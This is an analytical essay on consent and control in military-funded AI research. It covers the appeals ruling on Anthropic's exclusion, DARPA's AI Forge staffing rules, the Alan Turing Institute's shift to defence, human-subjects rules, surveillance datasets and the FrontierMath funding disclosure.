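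On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the developer means well. It found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

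The two decisions are compatible because they apply different statutes. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California court's view of Anthropic's motives. The judges thought motive didn't matter under the broader law. The ruling keeps Anthropic out of Defense Department work but does not bar it from the whole federal government.

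Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. There was no public sign of a decision by early December, and the exclusion remains in force for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

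In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit accepted restrictions built into a model as a reason for excluding its supplier. Irion (2026) argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that only such restrictions would reliably deter mass surveillance, and that contract terms would probably fail to prevent it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but that the court still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If the ambulance team sold the department a marking program that refused to run on weapons data, an official might be able to make a similar argument against the university.

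Anthropic's restrictions let it avoid agreeing to uses it opposed, but holding to them seriously harmed the company. The restrictions did not limit what the armed forces could do with other companies' models. A university in the same position would probably lose its contract sooner, since the department would need the university less.

### Should suppliers have a say in military use?

The government objects to such restrictions partly on democratic grounds. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and insisted that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the future of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If each supplier added its own moral conditions, a commander might also find mid-operation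 that one of them prohibited the next step.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical side of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about operational uncertainty when the armed forces depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

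Anthropic agreed with part of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The two sides disagree about whether the company wanted a role in individual cases. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call for permission to make an exception to a restriction. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

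The argument from democratic authority is strong against a supplier that wants to approve each operation. It is much weaker against limits that a supplier states before anyone signs a contract, because the government can read them and buy elsewhere, and the supplier has no veto over what the government does with other products.

"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it seems. On a classified network, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and outsiders rarely see their reasoning. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite. Irion adds that US constitutional limits on surveillance do little to protect people in other countries. Anthropic's restriction didn't protect them either, because it covered only Americans.

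An academic can accept that elected authorities should decide military policy and still refuse to contribute to a particular use, because their authority doesn't give them a right to her help. It does weaken her claim to control the tool after she has sold it to them. It also gives her a reason to take her concerns to Congress, which can bind both the department and every supplier.

### Before and after hand-over

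The ambulance team has the most control before it hands anything over. It can choose a question that is hard to adapt for targeting, collect no pictures of people, pay for the sensitive parts with private money and turn down a programme if it can't accept the licence. A university with a veto could also stop the transfer. Each choice has drawbacks, and a team that makes all of them may end up with no sponsor and a test that no agency runs.

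Contract terms are most useful when they require something that the team can check. A ban on using the tool for targeting is of little use if the work is secret, because the team can't see whether the agency complies. A promise to tell the team which office received the tool, or to share the results of any test on ambulances, would be easier to verify, although an agency might refuse to make either promise for classified work. The team should ask for these terms before it signs, because the agency has little reason to agree once it has the tool.

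After handing over a test, the team can stop updating and repairing it. That might matter, since models improve quickly and an old set of photographs soon becomes too easy. A well-funded agency could hire others to renew the test, but smaller users might stop using it. Keeping some photographs private also gives the team some control for as long as others need the team to run the test.

Researchers can object publicly only if they know how their work is being used. The KAIST boycotters obtained a promise because the university had announced its plans, and Kistiakowsky knew about the barrier because he had helped to design it. The ambulance team may never learn that its tool has reached a classified network. If it finds out, it can embarrass the agency and warn other researchers, but under the MIT License it can't require anyone to stop using the tool.

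## Whether researchers and universities are free to say no

A team can set terms for the use of its work only if it could turn the project down. A tenured professor usually can. The doctoral student who writes her software may depend on the same grant for his rent, and a university may depend on the same government for much of its income. Three tests help to show how much someone's agreement to take part is worth:

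- She knows who is paying and what the sponsor will probably do with the results.
- She has a real alternative, meaning that she could decline and still continue her research or earn a living.
- She can leave later without a penalty, such as losing her job, her degree or her right to stay in the country.

Ordinary jobs often fail these tests, since few employees can refuse a task and keep their pay. That doesn't make every employee's consent worthless. A failed test matters more when the work could contribute to killing, or when an employer changes the purpose of a job after filling it.

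### Who answers for a university

In its *Request for Information* (2026), DARPA asked universities whether they were interested in AI Forge. It allowed one response from each university, authorised by the vice president for research, the provost (the chief academic officer) or someone of similar rank, and barred submissions from individual faculty. Each university had to list the names and roles of the key faculty and research scientists who had contributed.

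The research office at the University of Colorado Boulder gave staff until 16 June to describe their work, then chose what to include in the university's response to DARPA. A professor could stay out by ignoring the notice. Those who replied had less control, because under DARPA's terms a university "consents" to having its response shared with outside advisers, some of whom may come from AI companies. A professor who doesn't want those companies to see her name depends on her research office to ask her first.

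Any subcontract would be with the university, so it makes sense for a senior officer to check what the university can deliver. The rule also lets a university refuse on behalf of all its researchers, but a provost's signature is weak evidence of what those researchers want.

Funding applications also need the university's support. According to GovSignals, a team may submit its own proposal but must attach a letter of endorsement from the administration. A professor whose university refuses might still join a team elsewhere, since co-leaders can come from different universities. Her own university would normally have to agree to a subcontract, though.

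### A laboratory that disagrees

Suppose a professor wants to lead a project on stopping AI agents from obeying planted instructions. A Canadian postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, who holds an H-1B work visa, devised the project's method. One of the professor's doctoral students, an American, objects to working for the military.

In June, DARPA expected to limit all key personnel to US citizens and permanent residents. The later rules on GovSignals' site apply that limit only to the project's leader and co-leaders. The Canadian could therefore serve as technical lead, but not as co-leader of a project based on her own idea. She couldn't present it on Pitch Day either, because only a leader or co-leader may do so. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also submit a justification form, a second form and two identity documents. DARPA requires approval before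 the person takes part in the pitch phase.

DARPA may have sound reasons to worry about foreign governments' influence on research. But the projects are supposed to be open, so the rule stops the Canadian from leading work that anyone in Canada could later read. Her problem is the reverse of the student's, since she may want to say yes.

A student could end up on the project without making much of a decision. The application doesn't have to name students or postdoctoral researchers, so the professor can promise the labour of "two doctoral students" before asking any. This helps professors who hire after winning a grant. But GovSignals says that teams should be largely final by the time of the award and that later changes need approval, and its published rules contain no procedure for someone who withdraws for reasons of conscience. The project budget can cover students' stipends and tuition,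 so a student who leaves may need to find other funding for both.

Researchers who refuse to join a project may already have contributed to it. Teams must disclose the intellectual property they bring, which could include laboratory software that those researchers helped to write. If the researchers assigned their rights to the university or released the code openly, they can't withdraw it.

The professor could avoid much of this by asking everyone privately before she applies and staffing the project only with volunteers. She would also need other money to pay those who decline, which a laboratory with several grants can find fairly easily but one with a single sponsor can't.

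| | Knows the sponsor and likely use | Has a real alternative | Can leave without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Usually knows the sponsor; may never learn of later classified use | Often, if another funder will support her | Keeps her post, but may lose staff and equipment |
| Postdoctoral researcher | Often depends on the professor's account | Limited, especially if one grant pays the salary | May lose the salary; on an H-1B visa, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or change status |
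| Doctoral student | Often depends on the professor's account | Can sometimes change supervisor, at the cost of time | May lose a stipend, research progress or a good reference |
| University | Sees the contract and can ask questions | Good for one small programme, poor if the state pays most of its bills | Can refuse a renewal more easily than break a contract |

Professors have the most power to accept a project and tend to have the least to lose by leaving it, because tenure protects their jobs, whereas a student's career may depend on the professor's opinion. A rule that lets students decline without giving their supervisor a reason would help more than general encouragement to speak up.

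### The Turing Institute and the minister

An institution can also be too dependent to refuse. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity backed by more than a dozen leading universities. Since 2015 it has worked on health and the environment as well as defence. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, demanded that it focus on defence, security, intelligence and "sovereign" AI (technology under Britain's control), The Stack reported.

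In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute received £100 million of core funding for five years. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reports that employees alleged Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not make defence its focus. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* states the threat as fact.

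In August, staff sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, the regulator for charities in England and Wales, warning that the institute was at risk of collapse. They accused its leaders of misusing public funds and overseeing a "toxic internal culture", according to the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*. The whistleblowers spoke to the BBC anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

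Their complaint was not mainly a moral objection to military work. More than 90 staff had complained to the board the year before about cost-cutting and redundancies, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), one employee argued that a single focus was "too narrow" for a technology with so many uses. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the magazine that some defence work would be welcome, but that making it almost the institute's only subject would be "a perversion" of its original mission. He also suspected that the government was using defence as cover for the institute's wider failures.

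The government had a case too. Its technology ministry said that an institute so reliant on public money should expect the government to have "some kind of input" on its future. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records Lord Vallance, a minister, telling Parliament that the institute needed to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model. Before Kyle's letter, an independent review had found clear value in the institute's work but said that its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

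These are good reasons to reform an institute, and taxpayers don't owe any researcher permanent support for a favourite topic. But these reasons give less support for choosing defence in particular. How the demand is made also matters. If a minister announces new priorities for the next grant, an institute has time to look for other money, but a threat to its current funding leaves little time to do anything except comply.

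The institute's leaders complied that August. Its chair, Doug Gurr, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that at a time of national need it was "our duty" to help protect the country. They promised to strengthen ties with defence and security agencies. The institute said it would close, complete or spin out a "significant" number of projects. Some health and environmental work would continue where it suited the government and private funders. Staff learned that more of them would face redundancy or the end of their contracts.

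Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. By then the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Gurr later told the BBC that a third party had investigated the whistleblowers' claims and found "no substance" in them. He may have meant an independent investigation that, Charity Times reports, followed an earlier complaint to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, and found no concerns. The reported findings don't show whether staff had any real say in the change of direction.

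Kyle left the technology ministry in the September reshuffle, but the policy continued. In October the institute asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had recently commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise its board on defence and intelligence. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) also lists plans to forecast weather and ocean conditions and cut emissions, so the institute hadn't become purely military.

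### The 2026 review and what followed

UKRI's 2026 midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute largely confirmed the government's direction. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but describes strategic alignment and value for money as "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also wanted clearer priorities, a return to external scientific advice, and better representation of the institute's partners on its board. UKRI would help the incoming chief executive prepare a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine.

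The new head, George Williamson, has described the mission broadly. UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, summarising a Guardian interview, reports that he wants to treat climate problems as part of national security, alongside defence. The institute plans work on farming, weather forecasting and disinformation.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that an academic review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. This was presumably the assessment UKRI had promised. The government can fairly cite it as evidence that the reforms are working, but a review of value for money doesn't show that the institute could have kept its old mission if its trustees had wanted to.

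English charity law requires trustees to make their own decisions in the charity's interest. But trustees who expect that refusing would ruin the charity have a strong reason to accept. The institute knew exactly what the minister wanted, so it met the knowledge test. It did badly on the other two tests, because no other funder was likely to replace £100 million quickly and leaving the government's programme might have forced it to close.

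Staff who join the Alan Turing Institute now have a better choice than those who were there in 2025. The institute told applicants in a 2026 advertisement for a two-year research post that they would build AI methods to help intelligence analysts decide which data to examine first. It named defence and national security agencies as partners and required eligibility for a security clearance. Applicants had to state their current nationality, nationality at birth and where they had lived for the past five years. Anyone who takes that job knows its purpose in advance, but a health researcher who joined in 2023 had no such warning.

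Williamson's broad definition of security may allow some civilian projects to continue, but it could make it harder for researchers to know how their work is likely to be used. A scientist who forecasts sea ice for an institute with defence at the core of its mission might reasonably wonder whether the navy plans to use her results.

### How much researchers depend on defence money

American computer scientists have relied on defence money for decades. NSF's annual surveys suggest that the Defense Department has recently paid for roughly a third or more of federally funded computer-science research at universities. The surveys count the Applied Physics Laboratory as part of Johns Hopkins, so the share at a typical university is probably lower.

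The main civilian alternative is NSF itself, and its future is uncertain. It received about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, but the president requested $4.0 billion for 2027, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Congress sets the final budget, and it rejected a similar cut for 2026. NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*.

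Even researchers with money for salaries may lack the computing they need for AI research. Ellen Zegura, acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said at a public information-gathering session that NSF would be "priced out" of the most advanced computing, FedScoop reported. She wants researchers to have broad access to the level just below. If that level falls too far behind, a professor who wants to evaluate frontier models may have to rely on either the companies that sell them or sponsors such as DARPA that can arrange access.

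Researchers who turn to NSF may not avoid the military either. In October the Defense Department and NSF set up a broad agreement to coordinate research and put promising technology into use faster. The department says the agreement covers AI Forge and a network of remotely programmable laboratories, among other projects. Most NSF grants have no such connection, but a researcher who wants to avoid defence work now has to check more than the funder's name.

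AI Forge puts little financial pressure on universities by itself. Its reported $40 million is less than half a per cent of one year's NSF budget, and AI specialists can often find well-paid work in industry. But a large and lasting cut in civilian funding would make even a modest defence programme hard to refuse.

Britain still offers academics plenty of civilian funding. According to techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*, UKRI is allocating £555 million to defence and security, in partnership with the defence ministry, and more than £1.6 billion to AI. Some of the AI money also has security uses. The Turing's project for intelligence analysts has a £1 million grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a civilian funder within UKRI.

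Japan shows that universities can resist military money when they act together. In 2015 its defence ministry began funding university research directly for the first time, through a scheme for work with likely defence applications. Altmann and colleagues report that in 2017 the Science Council of Japan objected to the government's involvement in the research and called for more civilian funding. University applications fell from 58 in the scheme's first year to about a dozen in 2018. Applications later recovered, so the council's stand seems to have delayed universities' involvement more than prevented it.

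### Bavaria's law against civil clauses

In July 2024, the Bavarian parliament passed a law to support the German armed forces. The law forbids the state's universities from restricting their research to civilian use and allows Germany and its allies to use the results for military purposes. It also says that universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so when the state government decides that national security requires it.

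Under the law, the state could require a university to take part in a military partnership even if every professor there opposed it. Supporters can argue that the law frees professors who want to do defence research, but that doesn't justify a duty to cooperate. Opponents, including the education union GEW, challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025.

The law doesn't require any individual professor to work on weapons, and Germany's constitution protects professors' freedom to choose their research. Doctoral students and technicians have less protection because employees normally have to follow reasonable instructions, and in Bavaria they can no longer cite a civil clause.

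### Protection for people who object

A conscience clause gives an individual the right to refuse certain work without stopping colleagues from doing it. The best-developed examples come from medicine and animal research.

A 1974 American law lets people refuse to assist with research funded by the federal health department if it would violate their religious beliefs or moral convictions. No equivalent law appears to cover research funded by the Defense Department. Even in medicine, the protection has been hard to use. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist with an abortion couldn't sue under the related conscience law. She had to rely on the health department, which later got the hospital to change its policies.

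American employers must also accommodate religious objections unless doing so would be a substantial burden, and regulators count some deeply held moral beliefs as religious. This might protect a committed pacifist, but probably not a supporter of national defence who distrusts a particular targeting programme.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that Indiana couldn't deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who had resigned after his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. The ruling made leaving less costly, but it didn't give him his job back or require his employer to find him other work.

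A German case is closer to dual-use research. In the late 1980s, two doctors at a drug company refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug because armies might use it to keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation in a nuclear war. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 1989 that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when assigning work. But the court also accepted that the employer might lawfully dismiss an objector if it had no other work for them. The doctors' position resembles that of an AI evaluator whose test could protect hospital patients or improve a weapon.

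Italy's 1993 law on animal experiments allows researchers, technicians and students to declare a conscientious objection and forbids anyone to penalise them for it. Employees who object have a right to other duties at the same grade and pay, and universities must offer students alternative ways to complete their courses. Institutions must also tell people about the right to object.

Universities could adopt a similar rule for military AI research without a new law. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that students should clearly opt in to classified work, but that would leave out AI Forge's projects, which are meant to be open. A better rule would apply to any project with a defence or intelligence sponsor and would let a student decline through an office outside the laboratory. The university would also need a small reserve to pay that student while he found another project. Six months'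 stipend is small beside a $1.5 million award, and without it the student in the example couldn't afford to use his right to leave.

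## The consent of study participants, people in datasets and benchmark contributors

Military and intelligence evaluations of AI also depend on people who aren't researchers and who, unlike a doctoral student who joins a defence project, may not know that they are contributing to one. Some attempt a task while researchers record how they do, some appear in the photographs or documents that a test uses, and some write its questions. American rules protect study participants fairly well but people in public datasets very little, while people who write test questions rely mainly on their contracts for protection.

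### What a study with people looks like

A model's score on a test doesn't show how much the model would help a person, so some evaluators run experiments on people. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The novices worked alone in a biology laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. About 5% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, although the group with models tended to get further through the steps.

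An ethics board approved the study plan, and every participant gave written consent. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and could leave without losing pay for time already spent. The bonus gave them some reason to stay, but these terms were still much better than those a doctoral student usually gets. Participants had no say in the study's design or publication. An advisory board that included national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the study and approved its release.

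Results were very different for work done on a computer. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. To judge whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, officials need both kinds of study, and both require volunteers.

Military studies often use war games. Lamparth and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and informed consent from the 214 experts who played their Taiwan crisis game. They also used background details from the first 107 players, such as age and experience, to create the imaginary players that the language models simulated. An expert who is willing to play a war game might still want to know that a language model will simulate people like her.

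### The Common Rule and the military's additions

Most federally funded American studies of people come under the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies, including the Defense Department. Before a study starts, an institutional review board, usually a committee at the university, checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants will give informed consent. Many low-risk studies, such as simple surveys, are exempt from full review.

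Whether the rule applies depends on how the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines "research" and "human subject". Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge useful beyond the case at hand. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, either by dealing with that person or by using identifiable private information. A novice in a laboratory study is a human subject, but a chemist who writes benchmark questions usually isn't, because the study is about the model.

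Under the Common Rule, an ethics board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. The board can consider whether a war game will distress the players, but not whether the results will help an army choose targets, a use that worries many critics of military AI.

The Defense Department adds protections of its own in Instruction 3216.02, which the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints with Air Force additions. Many of them deal with the difficulty of refusing a superior:

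- Supervisors and commanders may not influence subordinates to take part, and may not be present while researchers recruit them or ask for consent.
- If a study poses more than minimal risk and recruits people in groups, an independent ombudsperson must be there to check that recruiters explain that taking part is voluntary.
- The consent form must mention any risk to a participant's security clearance or fitness for duty.
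- A commander or other authorised official must approve the study, so a commander may be able to stop it but can't order anyone to join.

A federal statute also limits when the department can waive advance consent in experiments it funds. The research must help develop a medical product that the department needs, and it must be research that could directly benefit the participant, so a test of a language model will almost never qualify.

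Classified studies need further approval. Michigan State University lists them among the cases the department itself must review, and the department's human-research office makes the final decision. The Air Force also wants consent forms to state the department's connection to the study, although a review board can waive this.

Intelligence agencies have a separate rule, *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It forbids them to conduct or pay for research on human subjects except under the health department's guidelines, and requires them to document consent. Presidents have imposed such limits since the 1970s, when the public learned that the CIA had given people drugs without their knowledge.

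### When a study becomes an operation

These protections apply only if the activity counts as research. The revised Common Rule, which took effect in 2018, excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions. Each agency determines which of its activities qualify.

About 60 comments addressed this exclusion and a similar one for criminal justice (Federal Register, 2017). Most opposed the exclusions, and many of the critics feared that more activities would escape the rule. The government replied that such operations had never counted as research, so it was only writing down existing practice. Even if that is true, the agency that wants to run an activity is left to decide whether the rule covers it. The exclusion probably weakens the executive order too, since the order relies on the health department's guidelines to define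 agencies' duties to human subjects.

Suppose forty Air Force intelligence officers each write a warning based on the same packet of reports. They use a language model that the testers have set to make occasional mistakes, and the testers record which officers notice them.

If a professor uses a Defense Department grant to run an exercise with military officers and publish a paper on how far people trust machines, the exercise is research. A review board must examine it, the officers can decline to take part, and their superiors must not be present when she asks for consent.

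The unit could run the same exercise to find out whether the model suits its own work, and give the results only to the officials responsible for the programme. Under the department's instruction, such internal evaluations do not count as research on human subjects. A commander could therefore order the officers to do the same work, at the same risk of embarrassment, and they would have no right to refuse. The research rules also would not stop a supervisor from seeing who missed the mistakes.

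The hardest case is one where a professor helps design a military unit's exercise and hopes to publish a paper from it. The Air Force holds that research on people aims at generalizable knowledge, so nobody carries it out "solely" in support of the military mission. Under that reading, her plan to publish would restore the protections for human subjects, but another agency might be less strict. If she only received the scores afterwards, with the names removed, her analysis might not count as research on human subjects.

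The exclusion makes sense because an army can't ask for written consent every time soldiers try out a new radio. That reasoning is weaker when a test records each named officer's judgment, because a bad score could affect the rest of an officer's career. A university could address this by treating any exercise its staff help run as research, whatever the agency calls it. If the agency refused, the university could at least insist that individual scores never reach the officers' superiors.

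### People in public data

Someone who appears in a dataset may have even less protection. Under the Common Rule, information about a person's behaviour is private if she can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording her. A student crossing a campus square can't expect that, so footage of her may fall outside the rule. The same is generally true of videos posted publicly. But Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019) points out that a person who expects strangers to overhear her in a café doesn't expect to end up in a permanent research dataset.

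Stanford University, Duke University and the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs built datasets from footage of this kind, and ethics boards approved all three projects. Stanford's dataset, Brainwash, came from a livestreaming camera in a San Francisco café, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*.

Duke's dataset is the best documented case. In March 2014 its researchers used eight cameras to film about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The team wanted to provide a benchmark for software that follows people from one camera to another.

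The ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request. The researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised for both departures in a letter published in The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that posters at every entrance to the area had explained the research and told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. This is weak evidence of consent, because people may not have read the posters, and those who did may not have foreseen what others would do with the film.

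Tomasi said that he had never worked on facial recognition and was interested only in how objects move. But *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists papers in which two Chinese military institutions, and companies linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, used the footage. It also lists work that IARPA and the US Department of Homeland Security carried out or supported. Of roughly 300 citations that Harvey and a colleague verified, 143 came from China and 57 from the United States. These papers show that researchers tested tracking software on the footage, but not that the footage improved a camera in use. Surveillance was still a foreseeable use, since the dataset's creators mentioned "surveillance and security applications" in a 2017 paper.

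Duke took the website down in April 2019, after press reports had led its ethics board to investigate. That ended official distribution and made the dataset embarrassing to use. One event planned around it for 2019 had to switch to data collected in China, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*. But Duke couldn't recall the existing copies, and said it had no way of knowing how people had used them. Researchers at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, found that the dataset remained widely used. Others had also built new datasets from it, including one for recognising faces in poor-quality images, so a student who objected in 2019 could no longer get her face removed from every copy and derived dataset.

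US intelligence and military agencies funded a facial-recognition project at Colorado Springs that photographed 1,732 people without their knowledge in 2012 and 2013, according to IAPP's *Students photographed for facial-recognition study*. The project was intended from the start to help the military identify terrorists. Biometric Update's *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced* reports that Terrance Boult, the professor in charge, defended the work and said that only researchers with a restricted licence could get the data. Such a licence would have prevented one of Duke's mistakes, but it doesn't help a student who would have objected to assisting the military at all.

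### Personal data inside commercial models

Most people are more likely to contribute data through a commercial AI model than through a university's camera. Khlaaf and colleagues warn about this route to surveillance and targeting. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Khlaaf says some companies are offering models already trained on commercial data to the military.

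It is harder to prove that personal data in such a model has helped anyone pick out a target. The main examples are Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender, which reportedly drew on personal data and had an error rate of nearly 10%. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that these systems are not the general-purpose models they are worried about. An army that wants to find someone may learn much more from phone records than from a model trained on that person's blog. The warning from Khlaaf and colleagues is still a good reason to keep personal data out of models meant for military use.

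An evaluator has an easier choice than a developer because she can often test whether a model reveals personal details by planting details of invented people in test documents. If she needs real people, she can recruit volunteers and ask for their consent.

### The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath

People who write test questions know that they are contributing, but they may not know who the work is for. The clearest case is a civilian benchmark of very hard math problems called FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, paid more than 60 mathematicians to help create it in 2024, and many of them didn't know that the AI company OpenAI was funding it.

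The mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark found out late that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI made the support public on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier model. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians had been unable to judge how their work might advance AI. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

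Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a final set of 50. Epoch AI first said in a LessWrong reply that its contract barred it from disclosing the funding source, but later said it could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both statements can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's name secret, and in that case Epoch AI could have given all contributors a useful warning.

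OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other critics pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running it on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. The mathematicians might have thought they were helping to warn of dangerous progress, when they were also giving one developer a way to progress faster.

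The harm shouldn't be exaggerated, since the contributors received payment and OpenAI had plenty of other hard problems to work with. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six significant contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part had they known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). This is weaker than a refusal, but it shows that the missing fact mattered to their decision. Epoch AI admitted its mistake and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start.

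### What contributors to defence tests learn

No general American rule appears to require that people who write defence benchmarks be given the information that Epoch AI now promises. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover them. Open programmes such as AI Forge name their sponsors publicly, but that helps a contributor only if she knows which programme her questions are for. Nobody seems to have surveyed these contributors, so it is hard to say how many find out who the sponsor is.

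Intelligence work can be less open. Executive Order 12333 lets an agency hire a private company or institution without revealing that it is the sponsor. A company could therefore pay a linguist to write questions in Persian for a test of an intelligence tool, and the order would not require anyone to tell her about the agency. Universities get more protection because their appropriate officials must consent to the contract, but the order doesn't require those officials to disclose the agency's role to a professor's students or to the outside experts the professor pays by the question.

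### Does publishing amount to consent?

Someone whose published work is used in a military test may be told that she consented by publishing it. This argument has some merit. If a researcher releases a benchmark under an open licence, she gives everyone permission to use it and can't reasonably call an army's use of it theft. Science would also suffer if authors could decide who was allowed to read their work.

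Permission to use research materials doesn't imply approval of how they are used, though. Lamparth and colleagues released most of their war-game materials under the MIT License while advising against using language models for such decisions in the real world. An army may run their code, but it can't claim their support for what it does with it, and they keep the right to object.

The claim is much weaker for people who never decided to publish. The researchers who released Duke's footage under an open licence couldn't consent on behalf of the students in it. Lamparth and colleagues handled this better by withholding information that would have compromised their players' privacy. The FrontierMath contributors' case is different because they had agreed to keep their problems secret. Someone who posts a holiday photograph chooses to publish it, but she could hardly foresee that it might help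 train a surveillance system.

### What a fair disclosure would contain

Epoch AI's promise covers funding and access. People who contribute to a defence or intelligence test need to know somewhat more, and they need to know it before they start:

- who is paying, including any agency behind a contractor
- who will own the questions, answers or recordings, and who will see them
- what the test is for, and whether the sponsor may use the results to improve a model as well as to judge it
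- whether anyone will publish the material, and under what licence
- how long a contributor can withdraw, and what nobody will be able to recall after that
- who will tell contributors if any of this changes

The linguist's version could be short: "A US intelligence agency is paying for these questions and will own them. It will use them to choose and improve a tool that summarises intercepted messages. You can withdraw your questions until 1 March."

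An agency might object that this reveals too much. The contractor could then leave out the tool and say only that the sponsor is a national security agency it can't name. An enemy would learn almost nothing from that, but a linguist who doesn't want to help any intelligence service would know enough to refuse. If the sponsor won't allow even that, a university can decline to recruit people for it.

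Researchers can't notify each person in a campus crowd individually, and posters are a poor substitute. If they need footage of people walking, they could hire volunteers for an afternoon. The scene would be less natural and the filming more expensive, but everyone filmed would have had a chance to refuse.
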